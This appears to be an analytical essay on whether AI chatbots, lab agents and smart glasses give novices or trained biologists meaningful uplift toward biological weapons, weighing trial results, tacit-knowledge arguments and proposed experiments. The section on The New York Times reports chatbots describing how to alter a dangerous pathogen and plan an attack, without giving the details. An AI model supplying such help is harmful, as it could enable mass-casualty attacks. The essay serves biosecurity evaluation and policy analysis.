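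A bigger gap is that the table covers only people with AI, so its counts can't measure uplift on their own. Hong and colleagues found that the AI and internet-only groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the generous count that the new analysis corrected. To know whether wrong advice reduced uplift, researchers need to recount the internet-only group from its notebooks in the same way.

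Fourteen people in the group without AI succeeded at the DNA task, but the published success rates don't show how many had used the right materials and method. If 29 had, as in the AI group, choosing would have been about equally hard with and without AI, and the chatbots' mistakes would explain only why AI gave its users no advantage. If 45 had, the chatbots would have led people into mistakes they could have avoided with a search engine. The chatbots would also appear to have helped with the physical work, because 41% of the people with AI who chose correctly succeeded, compared with 31% of those without it.

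One result hints at the second explanation. Of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the AI group fell behind only at the last step of the DNA task. More people with AI progressed through the task, but fewer ended up with the right product. That could easily happen if chatbots gave good guidance on the procedure to people who were using the wrong materials. But the groups were only two successes apart, so chance could explain the result just as easily.

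### Wrong answers or weak questions

A participant could also have used the wrong materials because their question left out details the chatbot needed. The chatbot could then have given a wrong answer even though it would have answered an expert correctly.

Hong and colleagues think participants may have lacked skill in using the chatbots. Everyone received training that included advice on writing prompts, but use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image. METR adds that people may be slow to learn how to use AI well.

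Participants who used AI more did not clearly do better at cell culture, and neither did those who uploaded more images. Too few people succeeded at the harder tasks for Hong and colleagues to check those. The cell culture results are weak evidence against the idea that novices just needed to use the chatbots more. They are even weaker evidence on whether novices needed to ask better questions, since heavy users may still ask bad ones.

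Comparing older and newer models helps a little to separate these explanations. Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model gets both right. They also found the older models much less reliable when the prompt was poor. The effect of a weak question therefore depends partly on the model, because a better one can cope with what the novice left out.

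The latest models also scored higher on SecureBio's virology test, according to Hindustan Times. Without a human user, they scored between 55% and 61%, well above o3's score in 2025. But no novice in either comparison used a newer model's advice in a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably infer that future trials could find greater uplift, though how much greater depends on how well people can carry out correct advice.

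### How long laboratory skills take to learn

Nine days before the reanalysis came out, Jia and colleagues, also at SecureBio, argued that inexperience is a weaker barrier than people think. They ranked the skills that people call tacit knowledge by how long each takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
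| Recognising common failures whose remedies are documented | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues base this ranking on how long each kind of tacit knowledge would hold up a novice. Collins instead divides tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds, according to why it is hard to put into words. A bodily skill may be impossible to describe but take only a few weeks of practice, while a diagnosis that an expert could explain in a sentence may take years to learn to make.

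They argue that training materials for the basic skills are widely available and that many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

Olvera takes the opposite view, describing biology as an apprenticeship, more like plumbing or surgery than like other sciences. She says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get a pipetting step to work, because a good result depends on the liquid, the speed of the hand and the temperature of the room. Scientists also learn the quirks of their own equipment. Someone working alone may take weeks to discover why an experiment keeps failing, or may never discover it. A reader with experience of DNA work replied that basic hand-eye coordination and knowing how to use a pipette are enough for the vast majority of solutions.

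The trial offers a rough check on both the ranking and Olvera's account. Novices worked without supervision for 156 hours, or about four weeks full-time. They pipetted so badly at first that on the second day the organisers introduced an easier standard for moving on to other tasks, but by the end about 80% had met the full standard. This fits the ranking's estimate of "weeks without" supervision fairly well and suggests that Olvera's account exaggerates the difficulty of basic pipetting, though it may still be right about more delicate work.

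The results on the harder tasks fit Jia and colleagues' explanation less easily. Most of the people with AI who had the right materials and method for assembling DNA still failed. Jia and colleagues could argue that four weeks of practice is near the bottom of their "weeks to months" range, and that these people needed a little longer. Olvera could argue that they lacked the judgement she describes. The success rate doesn't show whether they were learning slowly or would never have worked out the problem alone.

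The two sides agree that expert judgement is a barrier, and Olvera says technology could eventually replace some of it. They disagree mainly about whether a dangerous project would require that judgement. The trial can't settle this because it tested separate tasks rather than a whole project.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test, without a laboratory, whether the chatbots' wrong answers came from weak questions or from gaps in the models' knowledge. An expert would add the missing details to questions that novices asked in 2025, and the researchers would give both versions to the same mid-2025 models. If the models answered only the expert's versions correctly, the novices' weak questions caused the errors. If the models got both versions wrong, they lacked the necessary knowledge.

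Separating the effects of bad advice and missing skill takes a new bench trial, though it could be much simpler than the last one. Researchers would recruit novices for the DNA task alone, give them all internet access, and give a randomly chosen half a card stating the right materials and method. Because the choice was random, the two groups would be equally able on average.

Suppose about 20% of the people without the card succeeded. If choosing was the main obstacle and the 41% figure is a good guide to manual skill, about twice as many should succeed with the card. If the people who chose badly in 2025 also lacked the manual skill, the card would make little difference. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, so the trial would need roughly as many people as the original.

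Such a trial would show how much perfect advice about materials helps, but a chatbot can also advise people during the physical work. To measure the effect of that advice, researchers could run another trial in which everyone gets the card and half also get a 2026 chatbot. If the chatbot group did clearly better, advice would be making up for some of the missing skill. If a large trial found that both groups had about the same success rate, and most people in both still failed, missing skill would be a much better explanation than it is now.

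## Help by image, by agent and for trained users

The novices in Active Site's trial typed questions to chatbots, sometimes uploaded photographs, and did all the laboratory work themselves. People who expect larger effects point to systems that watch the work as it happens, agents that run experiments, and users who already have some training. Sandbrink had described multimodal assistants and laboratory robots in 2023, so nobody invented those claims to explain away the trial. Any of the three claims could still become an excuse if its supporters never say what result would count against it.

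### A model that watches the work

The experts who write troubleshooting questions have already picked out the details that matter, which a novice may not notice in the lab. An AI system that monitors the work through a camera could reduce this problem by pointing out a missed step before the mistake wasted several days. It would help less with mistakes nobody can see, such as a solution mixed at the wrong strength the day before. It could also coach a novice's hand movements, but the novice would still have to practise them.

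LabOS, one attempt at this, combines smart glasses, an AI model that gives the wearer instructions and warnings, and a robotic arm for tedious jobs such as mixing. In Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, Cong, a professor who helped develop it, says that after one week of LabOS training, junior scientists got results on one procedure that he couldn't tell apart from experts' results.

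That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the glasses contributed. People can learn a lot in a week of practice, so researchers would need to compare those who wore the glasses with similar people who spent the week with written instructions or a human teacher. A junior scientist may also have spent years at university, and would then know far more than the novices in the bench trials.

Scripps AI Enablement, in a summary of the LabOS research, reports that the system's model detected errors in laboratory videos it hadn't seen before with more than 90% accuracy, better than Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But half the videos in the developers' collection contained errors, and real work is rarely so evenly divided. Suppose a hypothetical system catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. Someone who makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 steps would get 45 correct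 warnings and 95 false ones, while someone who makes 500 would get 450 correct warnings and 50 false ones. Such a system might therefore suit a clumsy beginner better than a competent technician, provided the beginner could work out what to do after each warning.

Earlier results were less promising. Romero-Severson and colleagues gave up on video and speech after their volunteers found them distracting and the model referred to a button that didn't exist. In the larger trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from uploading more images. The odds ratio for cell culture was 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. This result is weak evidence about a system that watches continuously, because a novice who uploads a photo must first realise that something is worth photographing.

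Models might also help by showing people what to do. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and an AI-generated video made for the novice's exact equipment would be better still. *LabInstruct* (2026), a test of eight video-generating models, suggests that this is some way off. The models often kept the scene and objects looking right but left out actions, put them in the wrong order or made them hard to see, and they did worst on long procedures. The paper concludes that they are unreliable as standalone sources of laboratory instruction. A convincing video of the wrong procedure could be worse for a novice than no video, because the novice has no reason to doubt it.

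The claim that AI helps novices more when it can watch them work is easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use either AI glasses that watch and correct their work or a text chatbot. Suppose 69% of the chatbot group succeeded at cell culture, as in 2025, and 85% of the glasses group did. With about 110 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding no clear gain would count against the claim for the models tested, and a second such result with better models would be hard to dismiss.

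### Agents that design experiments

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could improve a common, harmless procedure for assembling and copying DNA. Over five rounds, GPT-5 proposed changes to the first part, scientists tried them and uploaded the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to plan the next round. It also suggested 13 changes to the second part, all at once. From the same amount of DNA, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure.

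OpenAI writes that GPT-5 introduced "a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x". But by OpenAI's own figures, the new mechanism accounted for a 2.6-fold gain, while a change to the second part, which OpenAI calls "unexpectedly simple", accounted for a 36-fold gain. Many of the most promising versions of the first part did less well when the scientists retested them. This often happens when people pick the best of many single measurements (44, in this case), because some of the best results are due to luck. OpenAI retested its winner several times, so the final result is more trustworthy than the early ones.

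The experiment doesn't measure uplift. OpenAI compared GPT-5's versions of the procedure with the standard one, and nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved in five rounds on their own. The scientists were also professionals, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts solve problems, so she could accept this result without changing her view of novices.

In the second demonstration, robots replaced most of the scientists' manual work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, to lower the cost of making a harmless protein without growing living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions and cut the cost to 40% below the previous record.

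*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the scientific paper on the project, says that the automated laboratory designed, ran and interpreted the experiments. That is true of the repeated cycle, but people did a good deal of work outside that cycle. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, described who did what, based on an interview with Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo.

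| Job | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and setting the limits | People | People |
| Designing the experiments | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Laboratory work | Scientists, with a robot tried separately | Robots, with people handling the ingredients |
| Recording the results | Scientists | Automated laboratory |
| Planning the next round | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |

The biggest improvement in the Ginkgo project came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and a paper by the group that held the previous record, and also improved two of the main ingredients. Because these changes were made at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the AI. Michael Jewett, who led the group that held the previous record, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But Buntz reports that GPT-5 had suggested the central substitution in Jewett's recipe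 before it had access to the paper, so it wasn't merely copying.

GPT-5 also made few obvious blunders. After running the 480 plates of reactions it designed, the team found fundamental flaws in only two. However, software had already checked each design and rejected anything the robots couldn't physically do, a safeguard that a novice working at a bench with a chatbot doesn't have.

### What the robots left to people

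Red Queen Bio also tried a robot on the DNA procedure. One of GPT-5's early changes improved the robot's results 2.13-fold over its own baseline and scientists' results 2.39-fold over theirs. The robot was therefore nearly as good as the scientists for choosing between recipes, but it produced only about a tenth as many successful copies. OpenAI says one possible reason is that the nuances of how people handle cells, a form of somatic tacit knowledge, are hard to reproduce.

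The Ginkgo system still needed experienced operators, and OpenAI tested it on one protein in one kind of reaction. After Active Site's results came out, Transformer wrote that automated laboratories were starting to reduce the need for hands-on knowledge, but that tasks such as protein synthesis were still too complex to automate fully. The Ginkgo project had just automated much of one simple kind of protein synthesis, which is compatible with Transformer's claim. A novice who rented such a laboratory would still rely on the skill of its operators.

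Research on more general robots is at an earlier stage. LabVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, attempts fixed laboratory procedures in simulation. The paper, *LabVLA* (2026), ranks such systems from "Apprentice" to "Scientist" and describes its own model as one that only follows protocols. The model doesn't revise a protocol after a measurement or decide when the work is finished. The simulation also leaves out the drifting equipment, contamination and unexpected failures of real laboratories.

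*LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system for laboratory work in which machines do some steps and people do the rest. The system looks for defects in a written protocol, repairs them and assigns each step to a suitable machine or person. It corrected errors better than leading language models in a test that included real mistakes from protocols written by iGEM participants. Those mistakes are more realistic than ones that experts add on purpose, but correcting them is still a written task.

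These demonstrations show that agents can improve a harmless procedure when they get a clear numerical score after each attempt. The prediction for biological weapons goes much further, because it requires agents to replace the skills that novices lack. OpenAI and others could make that prediction easier to check by counting how often an experienced person has to step in during each project. If agents kept getting better at designing experiments but the number of interventions didn't fall over several years, the claim that they were removing the need for laboratory skill would look wrong. A direct test, which nobody appears to have published, would give novices a harmless goal and an automated laboratory whose staff were not allowed to advise them, and would give half of the novices an agent.

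### Were novices the wrong people to study?

The critics who said Active Site had tested the wrong people expected experts to benefit first, because experts ask better questions and can spot bad answers. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest this as one reason their result differed from reports of AI speeding up trained researchers' work. Transformer reports similar results from Google's and Anthropic's own tests, in which models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor judgement.

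Past attacks are another reason to consider trained users. Aum Shinrikyo had scientifically trained members, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were probably the work of a senior government researcher. But that researcher needed no AI, and people who can already do everything have little to gain from it. The largest gains may go to people with partial training who are stuck on one or two things, such as a biologist moving into an unfamiliar speciality.

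The trial provides only a weak check on this. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how much AI helped people with more or less biology experience (p = 0.27). However, 84% of the participants scored 10 or less out of 30 for experience, so the trial mostly compared beginners with other beginners.

How much trained users matter also depends on how many steps a project has. Earlier in the debate, a reader had estimated that the United States had about 1,500 people for every biology doctorate. In an invented example, a project has seven steps that must all succeed. AI raises a trained person's chance at each step from 70% to 80%, and a novice's from 10% to 20%.

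| | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance of finishing with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained person | 8% | 21% |
| Novice | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 78,000 |

The trained person gains about 13 percentage points, roughly 10,000 times as much as the novice. If the same share of each group wanted to cause harm, trained people would add more to the total risk despite their small numbers. But if AI raised the novice's chance at each step from 20% to 30%, the trained person's gain would be only about 600 times as large as the novice's, and novices would add more. Which group adds more risk depends heavily on how capable novices are without AI, so a trial of novices is useful even to someone who worries mainly about trained people.

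### Finding comparable experts

Nobody appears to have published a bench trial that measures how much AI helps trained biologists. One difficulty is that experts differ from one another more than novices do, ranging from researchers three years past a doctorate to laboratory heads with 20 years' experience. If a study randomly assigns a few dozen of them, one group may easily end up with the better scientists.

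The critics' proposal to compare each expert with themselves, with and without AI, would allow studies to use fewer people. Suppose scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and a person's scores on two matched tasks have a correlation of 0.8. Detecting a one-point gain 80% of the time would take about 130 people split into two groups, but only about 15 if everyone did one task with AI and one without. However, the tasks have to be equally hard for everybody. An expert may have done one of them many times before, or may learn something on the first that helps with the second. Researchers can even this out by varying the order of the tasks and which one is done with AI, but they would need more than 15 people to do it properly.

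If trained people gain first, such a study should find a clear saving in time or a higher success rate. A well-powered trial that found neither, or found that novices gained more than doctoral students, would count against the argument. According to Transformer, AI companies are reportedly investing in trials of biologists in real laboratories, so there may soon be an answer if the companies publish the results.

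### A different warning

The public warnings of 2023 were largely about people with no training. A critic could object that those who gave these warnings appear to be retreating when they turn to experts after a disappointing trial of novices.

Concern about experts isn't new. In 2023, Oliver Crook was already more worried about scientists with doctorates than about high school students. Amodei's essay of January 2026 came out before the trial's results. In the passage that Transformer quotes, he fears that AI will help malicious people of average ability, and adds that it may let experts do even more damage. The claim about experts is consistent with what he told Congress in 2023 if it adds to the warning about novices, but if it replaces that warning, the total risk would need to be estimated again. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had rated help for experts as a lesser risk than help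 for novices.

Experts still disagree about whether novices or sophisticated actors are the greater worry. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors. But *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said that AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Seventy per cent thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. The two groups have different backgrounds, and their opinions don't measure uplift.

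Bettelheim and Owens also describe a report in which Anthropic said it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two, researchers sought help with experiments to make dangerous viruses more potent. Anthropic said that intent was hard to determine and that the cases did not show its model was creating imminent threats. The cases show that trained people want this kind of help, but not that it makes them much more capable.

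### What experts showed The New York Times

Much of the case for worrying about expert users comes from experts who have tried the models. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (late April 2026) is based on more than a dozen conversations that scientists had with chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot, said the chatbot had described how to alter a dangerous pathogen and plan an attack with it. He was most disturbed that it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, who had worked on both 2023 MIT experiments, provided other conversations.

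The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts. One, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, which he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He was concerned, however, about experienced people using AI.

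The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its experts had judged the answers they reviewed to be harmless and already public, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. An OpenAI spokesperson said that one of Esvelt's examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm." Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act, though she accepted that AI posed risks and said Anthropic's models refused some harmless requests as a precaution.

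Sanderford's argument, which sceptics had been making for years, is a fair reply to a transcript, because an expert can recognise a good answer without showing that a less skilled reader could use it. It is a weaker reply to Kuhn, who was concerned about readers with the skill to act. Relman's account raises the possibility that a novice's weak questions may matter less than they did in the bench trial if a chatbot supplies what the user should have asked for. But this is one expert's account of a conversation, and The New York Times withheld the most important details, so outsiders can't judge how useful the answer was.

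Most of the help in these conversations was information, planning and logistics. In that respect, the most alarming reports of 2026 are closer to the warnings of 2023 than to the claims about troubleshooting. The newspaper also reported that police in India had arrested a physician they accused of plotting an attack, and that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI answered that, judging by public reports, he had sought information already accessible online. If the police account is right, someone with medical training tried to use a chatbot to plot an attack, but that doesn't establish that the chatbot helped him more than a search engine would have.

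Researchers could test the claim behind the transcripts without publishing anything dangerous. Under secure conditions, similar experts would spend the same time on the same questions, some with a chatbot and some with only a search engine. Other experts would grade the results without knowing which tool had been used. If the graders rated both sets about equally in a large enough study, the transcripts would be evidence of what chatbots will write, but not of uplift.
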